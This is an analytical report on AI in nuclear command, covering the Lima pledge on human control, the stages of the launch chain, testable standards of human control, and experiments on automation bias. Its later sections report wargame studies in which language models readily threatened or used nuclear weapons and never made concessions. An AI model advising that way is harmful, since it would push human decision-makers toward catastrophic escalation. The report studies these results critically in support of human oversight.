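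China may have let the pledge fade. In that case, Xi made a concession to a departing president, and the white paper returned to a formula that leaves Chinese officials free to decide which systems are relevant. Alternatively, the pledge may be unchanged. Nuclear weapons are weapon systems, and it would be strange to consider them less relevant than drones. The white paper would then cover more than the Lima statement does, because it refers to weapon systems as well as the decision to use them.

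The second reading is better, mainly because the phrase is old. China used it in its 2021 position paper and again in its submission to the United Nations on military AI. Officials who repeat a stock phrase are probably not signalling a retreat. Still, the white paper was an obvious place for Beijing to make the Lima sentence part of its standing policy if it wanted to, and it kept the old phrase instead. As far as the published record shows, the pledge remains something Xi affirmed at a meeting.

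### What Trump and Xi have said since

Xi visited the White House in September 2026. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, quotes the Chinese readout of the summit, which affirms that "AI must be kept under human control". She reads this as an echo of the Lima statement. The passages she quotes from the American fact sheet describe a new dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but include no similar affirmation.

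The phrase "human control" applied to the decision to use nuclear weapons in Lima, but to AI in September. If a program had authority to order a launch while officers watched it and could switch it off at any time, its owners could argue that the AI was under human control. They would have a much harder time arguing that people controlled the decision, because the program would make it unless somebody intervened. The September wording also covers civilian systems unrelated to weapons, and the readout's reference to preventing "misuse and abuse" suggests that Beijing had these at least partly in mind.

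The other statement is Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November. He described the human role to CNBC in more than one way, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. He called for human involvement in "any" military decision that AI makes, but ruled out autonomy only for major actions. Later he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers far more than the others. A missile battery that picks its own targets makes a military decision with each shot, but few people would call each shot a major operation.

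All of Bessent's versions cover a nuclear strike, since it is a major operation by any definition. But they are weaker than the Lima statement because they require only human involvement, not human control.

Some cases show where the wordings come apart. The entries apply the most natural reading of each.

| Case | Lima statement | September readout | Bessent's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches nuclear weapons with nobody supervising | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
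| AI launches them unless an officer stops it | Probably ruled out | Unclear | Unclear |
| A simple timer launches them, without AI | Ruled out | Not covered | Unclear |
| AI starts a large conventional attack by itself | Not covered | Ruled out | Ruled out |

The timer is "unclear" under Bessent's account because his last version does not mention AI, while the others apply only to decisions that AI makes. The newer statements are weaker than Lima on nuclear weapons but go further on military AI in general, since the nuclear sentence in Lima did not cover conventional war. A government could honestly present them as building on Lima, and the looser wording does not show that either leader meant to withdraw the older promise.

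Bessent's account also needs confirmation. He spoke from memory in a television interview. He is a finance minister with no role in nuclear command, although he had led talks with the Chinese on AI before the September summit. The joint declaration that Xi, Putin and Trump issued in Shenzhen does not mention AI. More than a week after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The Lima sentence is better documented, because both governments published it in identical English within a day.

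As of early December 2026, Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in the middle of the month, and Reuters expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce. If both governments' readouts from Miami contain the same clause on human control and it names nuclear weapons, Trump will have adopted the Lima pledge himself. If the readouts share only a line about human "involvement" in military decisions, that would confirm what Bessent said, but the nuclear pledge would still rest on Biden's meeting and on the commitment that American diplomats repeated in New York.

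## Mapping where AI sits in nuclear command

A decision to use nuclear weapons passes through eight stages: sensing, warning assessment, conference and advice, choice of option, authorisation, transmission of the order, execution by crews, and termination. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between China and the United States, and a missile from a submarine near the coast may take less than half that. A leader who wants to launch before the attack lands has to fit every step from the first signal to firing into that time. The first four stages attract most of the interest in AI because software might save minutes there. A leader prepared to absorb the attack and respond later can take hours or days, and has much less use for faster software.

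### What the public evidence covers

Saalman's February 2026 survey for SIPRI covers China, India and the United States. Saalman first reviewed official documents for what each government has disclosed about its nuclear command and the use of AI in it. Saalman then listed the weapon and sensor functions that AI might improve, such as guidance or maintenance, relying mostly on technical journals, news reports and company announcements.

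Saalman found that the United States provides the most extensive official material, including presidential directives, Air Force doctrine and testimony to Congress, with China "trailing a distant second". Chinese official documents contain guiding principles but few operational details, so most of what Saalman reports about Chinese nuclear command comes from secondary sources, including a study for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, an American research centre. A longer list of American uses of AI may therefore only mean that Americans publish more.

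Saalman argues that the evidence on equipment is more balanced and would be a better basis for talks between governments. There is more of it, but much of it is speculative, and the executive summary overstates what outsiders know. The summary states that China "has integrated" precision guidance and other functions into several missiles and aircraft. In the chapter it summarizes, Saalman writes only that AI "has the potential to enhance" missile guidance, and that two bombers "may have some level of AI inclusion".

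Much of the equipment is also outside the chain of command. Saalman's examples include Chinese robot boats, satellites that look for aircraft carriers, and drones that photograph the surface of American B-52 bombers to speed up repairs. *On the Precipice*, the Federation of American Scientists' assessment of the American command system, notes that scholars and policymakers have studied the system's modernisation less than that of missiles, submarines and bombers.

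### From the first signal to the president

Sensing is already almost entirely automatic. Computers filter sunlight and other background signals out of the readings from early-warning satellites. People maintain the equipment and monitor the results, but they could not do the detection themselves.

At the next stage, officers judge whether the signals mean an attack and tell their superiors how confident they are. The United States requires "dual phenomenology", meaning that two different information sources must confirm an incoming ballistic missile before the country launches a retaliatory strike (Richter and Tom, 2026, *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*). The two sources are usually infrared satellites and radar. This helps because a reflection that causes a false alarm on an infrared sensor is unlikely to cause one on radar as well. Machine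 learning could help by classifying signals, predicting where missiles will land and merging data from many sensors. It could save time, but everyone further along the chain would then depend on its output.

If the officers think the attack may be real, the Pentagon's command centre sets up a conference call between the president and senior advisers, who normally include the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces. The president can ask for advice but does not have to take it. Machines connect the call and display the warning data. According to Saalman, the Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center lists "presidential and national voice conferencing" among the systems where it might use AI, but the survey does not specify what the AI would do. Software that cleaned up a bad line would hardly affect the discussion,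 but if it summarised the call for a president who joined late, it would determine what the president heard first.

The president then chooses an option. Planners prepare these options long before a crisis, and Strategic Command and other commands propose and vet the targets. Computers have long helped match weapons to targets. AI could also rank the options during a crisis or adapt them to new information, and some advocates want it to help commanders, including the president, choose among them, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball.

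There is no public confirmation that the United States uses AI in this way. In December 2024 the Pentagon announced trials of generative AI for uses including command and control and decision support, but Saalman does not mention nuclear planning when describing them. Saalman also cites research from 2024 and 2025 in which language models tended to escalate simulated conflicts. One suggested cause is that their training text contains much more about how wars escalate than about how they wind down. The models tested in 2024 are now old, so the results do not show how current models would behave, but they are a reason to test those models before using them for this work.

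### What Strategic Command has said

Strategic Command's statements about using AI have become more definite in under two years. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then its commander, said that AI would improve decision-making but that "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us". In March 2025 he told a Senate subcommittee that the command "will use AI/ML [machine learning] to enable and accelerate human decision-making". He said this would require more data scientists, and he saw opportunities to bring AI into the nuclear systems architecture. A year later, in a statement quoted by the Arms Control Association, his successor described AI and machine learning as "now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission, enabling the analysis and interpretation of vast data streams".

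The 2026 statement shows that the command uses AI for something important, but it doesn't specify the stage. "Vast data streams" could mean signals from warning satellites, intelligence on Chinese missile launchers, or maintenance records. The commander also linked the change to a Pentagon initiative for an "AI-first" workforce, which suggests that at least some of the AI use is ordinary staff work. The wording fits warning assessment and advice better than any later stage, but it doesn't establish that AI is used for either.

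Cotton ruled out letting AI make the decisions, and Biden's October 2024 framework also protects the human role in the critical steps before and after a decision. Neither of these US limits prevents AI from supplying information to the humans who take those steps. In his 2025 testimony, two months into Trump's second term, Cotton repeated the 2022 commitment to keep a human in the loop, including the words "initiate and terminate". That wording is clearer on termination than the joint statement France delivered at the United Nations that autumn.

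### From the order to the launch

Only the president can authorise the use of American nuclear weapons. No law requires a second signature, and no adviser can veto the order. The president reads out a code from a card so that officers at the command centre can confirm who is speaking, but they cannot tell from the code whether the president has understood the warning or had time to think.

The command centre then converts the decision into a short coded message and sends it over several networks, including very low frequency radio, which can reach submerged submarines. Machines encrypt, route and repeat the message. Saalman reports that the Air Force's Nuclear Weapons Center lists very low frequency receivers and bomber crews' terminals as further places where it might use AI. AI could plausibly be used to find a working path through a damaged network. This would not change the president's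 decision, as long as the software could not alter the message or create its own.

Execution involves more people than any other stage. Two officers sit in each underground launch centre for the Minuteman III, the American land-based missile. They compare codes in the launch order with codes from a locked safe, and they must act together to launch. In normal conditions, a second launch centre must also send its own launch command. Submarine crews need a code from outside the submarine to open a safe that holds a firing key. Many American weapons also have permissive action links, electronic locks that prevent a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. These locks are automatic, but they strengthen human control because they stop a weapon from working without an order from above.

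Saalman found no explicit mention of AI in connection with the Trident II, the American submarine-launched missile, and notes that the Minuteman III is not programmed to learn. Signs of AI are more common around the B-52, where AI helps with maintenance and mission planning. The B-52 carries both nuclear and conventional weapons. The United States promises human "control" over nuclear use but only "appropriate levels of human judgment" over conventional force, so software the Pentagon has approved for a conventional mission could be aboard the same aircraft on a nuclear one.

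Termination is the least documented stage. Bombers can turn back, but nobody can recall an American ballistic missile in flight. A leader who wanted to stop would have to reach crews who had not yet fired, over networks the war might have destroyed, and would also need a way to talk to the enemy. Saalman reports no use of AI for termination in either country.

### China's command chain

In its November 2025 arms control white paper, Beijing repeated its promise never to use nuclear weapons first and said it keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level its security requires. It also listed the capabilities it is building: "strategic early warning, command and control, missile penetration, and rapid response". It has not published how much evidence it would need before launching, how crews authenticate an order, or what role AI has in any of this.

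Secondary sources place nuclear authority with the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and suggest that its orders would go directly to launch units. Saalman adds that command decisions come from a joint operations centre in Beijing, while lower command posts are underground, on vehicles or in aircraft. These lower posts include joint theatre command posts, which reportedly collect and analyse warning data. If both accounts are right, warnings may pass through regional headquarters that the launch order bypasses. The sources do not establish whether Xi could order a launch alone or would need the commission's agreement, so it is unclear whose control the Lima statement would protect in China.

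Parts of this chain have been automated for several years. *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Systems of the People's Republic of China* (Cunningham, 2019) described automation of parts of the system, along with more mobile forces and better digital networks. This automation need not involve machine learning, and could mean little more than sending orders by computer instead of by telephone.

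*Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), a US Department of Defense report to Congress, gives the clearest official account of China's faster response, though it comes from China's main rival. The Pentagon assesses that China probably made progress in 2024 towards "early warning counterstrike". This is close to launch on warning, in which a country fires after it detects an attack but before the incoming warheads land. China probably added two infrared warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. Its satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can then confirm the warning.

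On those figures, about 26 minutes of a 30-minute flight would remain when the alert arrived. Leaders would have less than that to decide, because sending the order and firing China's missiles take time. Radar confirmation would also come later, since the incoming missile first has to rise into the radar's view. If leaders launched on a false alarm, China would unintentionally break its no-first-use promise.

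The Pentagon also points to a December 2024 test in which China launched several long-range missiles in quick succession, and estimates that China has loaded more than 100 silos with solid-fuel missiles. These are judgements by a rival military, which hedges most of them with "probably" or "likely" and does not publish the intelligence behind them. The white paper confirms that China wants early warning and rapid response, but not that it plans to launch before an attack lands.

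China is thought to store nearly all its warheads apart from their launchers, according to *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (2025), an estimate published by the Federation of American Scientists, so a silo loaded with a missile may not contain a warhead. Before a launch, crews would have to fetch and install a stored warhead, which involves many people and cannot be done within minutes. This is a strong physical safeguard against an automatic launch. But the estimate matches the Pentagon's count of more than 600 warheads only if some are assigned to the new silos. The Pentagon also expects China to keep many of its warheads at higher readiness by 2030. If it does, the safeguard will disappear for those weapons whether or not China adopts any AI.

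### Chinese research on AI and warning

Chinese research on AI concentrates on the early stages. Saalman reports that a state missile company began working in 2015 on deep learning to detect targets and combine data from several radars. The Air Force Early Warning Academy has reportedly worked on AI to predict the course of hypersonic gliders, which manoeuvre on their way to a target. Other military researchers have used AI in war games to assist human decision-making. One team connected an experimental system to commercial chatbots to teach it about unpredictable human opponents. Saalman does not link these war games to nuclear planning.

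Richter and Tom examined Chinese writing on missile warning and found a strong interest in data fusion, which merges readings from different sensors into one result. Fusion can reduce errors and keep a system working when one sensor fails. But a commander who sees only "attack, 98 per cent" may be unable to tell whether satellite and radar each detected the missile or one sensor's high-confidence reading outweighed the other's. Richter and Tom infer that China probably lacks a firm rule requiring two independent confirmations.

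Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about attacks that a system might miss, unlike American military analysts. More recently, a Chinese missile research official was praised for removing security measures that slowed command and control. Richter and Tom do not specify whether these measures were safeguards against unauthorised launch or ordinary computer-security checks.

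The inference about a two-sensor rule is plausible but weak, because research papers show what engineers are working on and a launch procedure would probably be secret. Richter and Tom say they can't judge the matter with high confidence, and they list evidence that would change their minds, such as separate algorithms for each type of sensor or signs that fused results are only advisory for the operators.

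Richter and Tom think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system. Part of their evidence is a 2021 article in the *PLA Daily*, the military's newspaper, whose author cited false alarms in 1980 and 1983 as a reason not to build one. They also cite the Lima statement as a sign that leaders understand the danger. Their judgement may well be correct, but it isn't independent evidence that China is keeping the pledge, because it partly relies on the pledge.

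The Jamestown Foundation, which also published Richter and Tom's analysis, has pointed out that a country could keep people in the decision-making process and still use AI for anything from processing warning data to autonomous targeting.

### Perimeter, the Soviet system for retaliation

The Soviet Union's Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand" in the West, is the best-known system for partly automated nuclear retaliation. It entered service in the mid-1980s and was meant to guarantee a response even if an attack killed the leadership in Moscow. Bruce Blair, an American expert on nuclear command, brought it to wide public attention in 1993, and the journalist David Hoffman described it in detail in *The Dead Hand* (2009), drawing on former Soviet insiders.

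In Hoffman's account, the leadership or General Staff would first activate the system in a crisis. Sensors would then look for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and the system would check whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If it detected explosions and the links had failed, authority would pass to a small crew of duty officers in a deep bunker. The officers could then launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As these flew across the country, they would broadcast launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

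Perimeter automated the detection of explosions, the check on communications, the transfer of authority, and much of the transmission and execution of orders. People still activated it in advance, and the duty crew decided whether to fire the command rockets. The United States once had similar rockets, but used them only as a backup for sending orders.

Former Soviet officials have disagreed about whether Perimeter could work without the crew. Some said the military had rejected designers' proposal for a fully automatic version, while others described a system that would trigger itself. Hoffman's account, in which the crew remained, is more detailed and more convincing, but outsiders have never been able to inspect the system. Even less is certain about its present form. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter still existed and was on duty, but did not explain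 how much of it was automatic.

A serious argument for Perimeter was that leaders who trust that retaliation will follow their deaths have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, so automation late in the launch process could give people more time to decide earlier on. The drawback is that a few junior officers, cut off from their superiors and dependent on the system's sensors, would have to decide whether to launch a retaliatory nuclear strike.

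If China or the United States built the version with a crew, that system could satisfy the literal wording of the Lima statement, which does not specify whose control it means. The version without a crew would be the automatic retaliation system whose status under the statement is unclear, and the two could look identical from outside the bunker.

### Which stages the Lima statement reaches

The table applies the two readings of "the decision" set out earlier. The narrow reading covers only the leader's approval of a strike, while the broad one also covers the steps leading up to it. The difference matters most for warning assessment and advice, where interest in AI is strong and the narrow reading requires no human.

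Choice of option is "unclear" on the narrow reading for the same reason that ranked strike options are. The table is also based on the assumption that a leader makes a separate decision after a warning arrives.

| Stage | AI reported or planned | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Chinese research on detecting targets | No | No |
| Warning assessment | Chinese research on data fusion; US use unclear | No | Yes |
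| Conference and advice | US plans to speed up human decisions | No | Yes |
| Choice of option | Chinese war-game research; no confirmed nuclear use | Unclear | Yes |
| Authorisation | None reported; the US has ruled out AI making the decision | Yes | Yes |
| Transmission of the order | Possible use listed by the US Air Force | No | No |
| Execution by crews | B-52 maintenance and planning; possible Chinese missile guidance | No | No |
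| Termination | None reported | No | No |

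## Defining human control so that it can be tested

A government can put a person at every stage of its nuclear command without giving that person anything to decide. Real human control depends on what the person can know and do, which the Lima statement does not specify. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, found broad agreement among governments that humans should keep control of nuclear decisions, but little clarity about terms such as "human on the loop" and "meaningful human control". A human "on the loop" watches a machine that acts by itself, and can stop it. "Meaningful" control usually means that a person has the information, time and authority to decide otherwise.

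### Three standards

A definition is testable only if some possible evidence would count against it. Three standards of rising strictness meet that condition. The human-act standard requires that no machine output can cause a launch until a person acts. The refusal standard adds that this person must be able to refuse and have the time and authority to do so. The independence standard adds that the person must also have information that did not come through the same AI.

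| Standard | Evidence that a country meets it | Evidence of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Human act | Launch equipment stays inert until people enter codes | Any route from sensor to launch that bypasses people |
| Refusal | Officers reject planted false alarms in exercises, without penalty | Rules that oblige officers to pass on every alarm, or a schedule with no time to question one |
| Independence | Officers can reach radar and satellite crews directly | One combined score, or two displays that draw on the same software |

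The human-act standard is the easiest to check because it concerns equipment. An engineer with access could check the wiring and software for any route to launch that bypasses people. Like the "positive human actions" in section 1638, the standard rules out a launch that goes ahead unless an officer cancels it. It also needs to require that the human act come after the warning. Otherwise a leader could switch on an automatic retaliation system in January and count that as the human act for a launch in June.

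The refusal standard concerns behaviour, so the evidence has to come from rules and exercises. The useful figure is how often officers reject a recommendation that the organisers of an exercise know to be wrong. A high rate of agreement between officers and software proves little, because the software may be right. The standard applies to the officers who assess a warning and the leader who decides. It fits launch crews less well, because a leader also loses control if crews feel free to ignore authentic orders.

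Independence is hard to establish because two AI models from different companies may share a blind spot if they learned from similar data. That is likely in this field. Su and colleagues point out that there have been very few nuclear crises to train a system on, so developers would have to rely on simulations or general text. Two models that learned from the same simulated attacks could easily make the same mistake about a real one.

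### Two false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, showed a large Soviet missile attack. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centre. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Data from a test scenario had got into the live warning computers. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations, found that none had detected a missile, and called off the alarm within minutes.

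The displays at the several headquarters all drew on the same computers, so their agreement did not confirm an attack, though it must have seemed to at the time. The officers were able to correct the error because they could reach the sensors by another route. If software had merged the sensor data and the test data into a single assessment, and nobody could check the underlying data, the same people in the same roles would have had much less control.

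The better-known case involves Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer in a Soviet early-warning bunker near Moscow on 26 September 1983. Oko, a new and partly automated satellite system, reported one American missile launch and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a malfunction. He later said he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not trust the new system, and ground radar had detected nothing. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for rocket flames.

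Oko, the Soviet early-warning system, could not launch missiles. Petrov had to report its alarm, his superiors had to assess the report, and the leadership had to order a launch, so the Soviet Union met the human-act standard that night. But it would also have met the standard if Petrov had reported the false alarm as genuine, his superiors had trusted him, and the leadership had launched. The standard therefore cannot show whether anyone was in control.

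No one can know whether Petrov prevented a nuclear war, though popular accounts often credit him with it. He had no authority to launch, and others further up might have caught the error when the radars detected no missiles. Much of what outsiders know about his reasoning comes from his own later interviews, in which he also said that his superiors reprimanded him for failing to fill in his log during the alarm. If that is right, it is a small piece of evidence about the refusal standard, because officers notice what happens to a colleague who refuses.

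He also had little independent information. In the first minutes, radar could not have detected missiles that were still below the horizon, so the lack of a radar detection was weak evidence against an attack. He had mostly background knowledge about how a war would probably start and how far to trust new equipment. An officer who sees only a combined score may have the same knowledge but be unable to apply it, because the score might not show how many missiles the system has counted.

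### How many minutes remain

The refusal standard requires time, and under launch on warning the incoming missile's flight time limits how much is available. The table covers a missile with a 30-minute flight and one launched from a submarine near the coast with a 12-minute flight. The four minutes for the first alert are the upper end of the Pentagon's estimate for China's satellites. The other entries are rough assumptions, and a real system could be a few minutes faster or slower.

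| Step | 30-minute flight | 12-minute flight |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite alert reaches the command centre | 4 | 4 |
| Radar confirmation and assessment | 8 | 2 |
| Reaching and briefing the leader | 3 | 3 |
| Sending the order, checking it and firing | 7 | 7 |
| Minutes left for the decision | 8 | −4 |

Radar confirmation is quicker in the submarine case because the missile starts closer to the coastal radars. Even so, the attack would land four minutes before the country could finish launching, even if the leader decided instantly. Skipping the briefing would save only three of those minutes. Skipping radar confirmation as well would give the leader one minute to decide, with no briefing and a single unconfirmed alert. A person would still give the order, so that launch would meet the human-act standard but fail the other two.

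These figures also support the best argument for using AI in early warning. If software cut three minutes from the assessment of a long-range attack, the leader would have eleven minutes instead of eight and could use the extra time to ask questions. But software cannot bring the missile into the radar's view any sooner. Acting without the radar would save the most time, but it would mean giving up the independent check. A government that adopted AI for speed might also use the saved minutes for something else, such as waiting longer before waking the leader.

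Time is short only for a government that wants to launch before the attack lands. A submarine-launched missile is also the most extreme case, because it might reach the capital in 12 minutes but take longer to reach silos far inland.

### What an alarm is worth

More time does not help a leader who misjudges what an alarm means. Suppose the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. The warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and raises a false alarm in one of every 10,000 hours without an attack. An attack would then occur about once in 114 years, and a false alarm about every 14 months. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the true chance of an attack.

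Over 100 million periods there would be about 100 attacks, and the system would detect 99 of them. It would also raise about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,099 alarms would be real, so an alarm would mean an attack about 1 per cent of the time. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer:

P(attack given alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001 × 0.999999) ≈ 0.0098

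A system with a 99 per cent detection rate would therefore be wrong about 99 of every 100 alarms it raised, because attacks are so rare. That rarity also makes a display that reads "attack, 98 per cent" dangerous. The figure could mean that the signal closely resembles that of a missile, or that an attack is 98 per cent likely once its rarity is taken into account. An officer with a few minutes to act might not know which meaning is intended.

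A second source can greatly change the assessment, but only if it is independent of the first. The table assumes that both sources have the same detection and false alarm rates.

| After the first alarm | Chance that the attack is real |
|---|---|
| No second source | 1% |
| An independent sensor also raises an alarm | 99% |
| An independent sensor detects nothing | 0.01% |
| The same software raises the alarm on a second screen | 1% |
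| A second sensor agrees, but 1% of false alarms fool both | 49% |

If the sensors were fully independent, the second would wrongly confirm only one of the 10,000 false alarms and correctly confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks. The 1979 displays correspond to the fourth row, because the extra screens added no information. The last row matters most for AI. If one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that misleads both sensors, such as a flaw in the software that reads them, the second sensor would confirm about 100 false alarms along with the 98 real attacks. A confirmed alarm would then be real only about half the time, compared with about 99 per cent of the time with fully independent sensors.

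The result also depends heavily on how likely the leader thought an attack was before the alarm. In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might be one in a thousand per period, and a single alarm would then raise it to about 91 per cent. This is a good reason to have a person judge the political situation, which no sensor can measure, but a leader who wrongly expects war will read a false alarm as near proof of an attack. If an independent sensor that should have detected the missiles did not, the probability would fall from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent.

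More information is not always better, however. Slovic and Lin (2026) warn in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current AI systems could overwhelm decision-makers with information during a crisis. For a leader with eight minutes to decide, one independent radar report is more useful than twenty summaries of the same satellite data.

### Experiments on automation bias

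The refusal standard fails in practice if people have the right to reject a machine's advice but rarely use it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error of ignoring good advice because it comes from a machine.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they completed ten harder ones, in which the aircraft was partly hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look at it. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then recommended an answer, and participants could keep or change their own. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether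 its source was described as extensively tested or still in testing.

People who knew least about AI changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Skill at the task also mattered. Participants with perfect practice scores changed their answers 18 per cent of the time, while those who got every practice round wrong did so more than 25 per cent of the time.

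These figures measure how often people changed their minds, including any cases where someone properly used good advice to correct a mistake, so they don't show how often AI misled people. The participants were also members of the public who had nothing at stake and had a picture to look at. An officer in a warning centre usually has no equivalent of the picture, because computers have already processed everything on the screen.

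Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could verify the answer for themselves. The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. Those percentages appear to include trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the modelled rates were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

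This result is encouraging because it suggests that training helps, but the experiment cannot establish that training caused the difference. The cadets were also much better at the task from the start, getting 77 per cent of practice answers correct, compared with 52 per cent for the public. An error rate of one in twelve is still high for a decision that a country may get to make only once.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion a far bigger problem than bias. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials roughly matches all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the "rejections" seem to include people whose first answer was already right and who had no reason to change it. Aversion can still be deadly. Being able to refuse a machine's advice protects against its errors, but it also lets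 a frightened crew overrule correct advice. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that, by Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

These experiments are an uncertain guide to nuclear warning. Participants received advice in nearly every round and knew that it might be wrong, whereas warning officers may go years without a serious alarm. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. Officers could therefore be least ready to doubt a warning system with an excellent record. The experiments also left out errors of omission, in which people fail to act because no alert appears.

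### Language models in nuclear games

Other experiments test the machine's advice instead of the person who receives it. In *AI Arms and Influence* (February 2026), Payne ran longer games than those in the 2024 wargame studies and used three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, as the players. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed state. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models played 21 games and 329 turns.

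The widely quoted result is that the models used nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Payne gives that figure for two outcomes. In 20 of the 21 games both sides made nuclear signals, such as alerts or demonstrations, and in 20 at least one side reached the level of tactical use, meaning strikes with smaller weapons on military targets. King's College London's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises*, describes the models as threatening nuclear strikes, and its headline refers to signalling rather than use.

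The models plainly threatened nuclear war very readily, but the 95 per cent figure for tactical use may overstate how often they chose to use a weapon. Payne assigned each action a number, with tactical use starting at 450, and counted how often a side reached 450 or higher. But some threats have higher numbers, including a "Strategic Nuclear Threat" at 850 and a "Final Nuclear Warning" at 950. If the count took each side's highest number, as the method suggests, a model that jumped straight to one of these threats would count as having used a weapon. The simulation also turned some choices into more extreme ones at random, to represent accidents.

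All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a less extreme action and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. None of the models made a concession, even when losing.

In the result most relevant to command, GPT-5.2 reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline alone may not explain the difference. Still, a model tested without time pressure is likely to give different advice when it is used where minutes matter.

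The rules of the game probably contributed, because the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a game in which two AI-run states in a border dispute found ways to avoid war. They did so again after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear use began only when League and Dawson told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the objective or something else in their design made the difference. If the objective matters this much, the instructions officers give a model should be examined as closely as the model itself.

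*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used a different method and found far less nuclear use. The researchers gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions, asked every question five times and collected about 380,000 answers. Each model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of its answers about escalation. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent depending on the model.

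Part of the contrast with Payne arises because one rate is counted per answer and the other per game. A player with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a weapon in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games, and with two such players nearly half of all games would include nuclear use. This calculation assumes that each turn is independent, which is not true of a real crisis, but it shows that a low rate per answer and a high rate per game are less contradictory than they look.

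The answers were also unstable, which is more worrying for decision support. All five runs agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. On 24 per cent, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models advising North Korea chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers, compared with 10 per cent for those advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine, and they had no human answers for comparison.

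The language of the prompt can also affect a model's advice. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Jensen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the last round of a scripted crisis, varying only the language. Some recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. An American and a Chinese officer could therefore ask the same model the same question in their own languages and get different advice, with no way of noticing. Asking the model again is a poor check, because the second answer can differ from the first for no good reason or repeat its mistake.

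None of these simulations shows what would happen in a real command centre. No government is known to give a language model the leader's role, and the models in these games had no advisers, no intelligence staff and no person reading their output before it took effect. Newer models have also replaced most of those tested. An experiment could test the refusal standard directly by putting trained officers through a realistic warning exercise, some with AI and some without, planting false alarms, and recording how often each group rejected them. Militaries may already have run something like this, but if so they have not published the results.

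### The dispute over a stricter definition

SIPRI's *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (March 2025) calls for governments to go beyond the "human in the loop" and discuss the precise level and degree of human control. It also proposes clear limits on the extent and type of AI in nuclear systems. One reason is that operators may trust a system too much or too little even when the rules leave them in charge. Su and colleagues add that the governments that promised human control over "critical" actions have not fully specified which actions those are.

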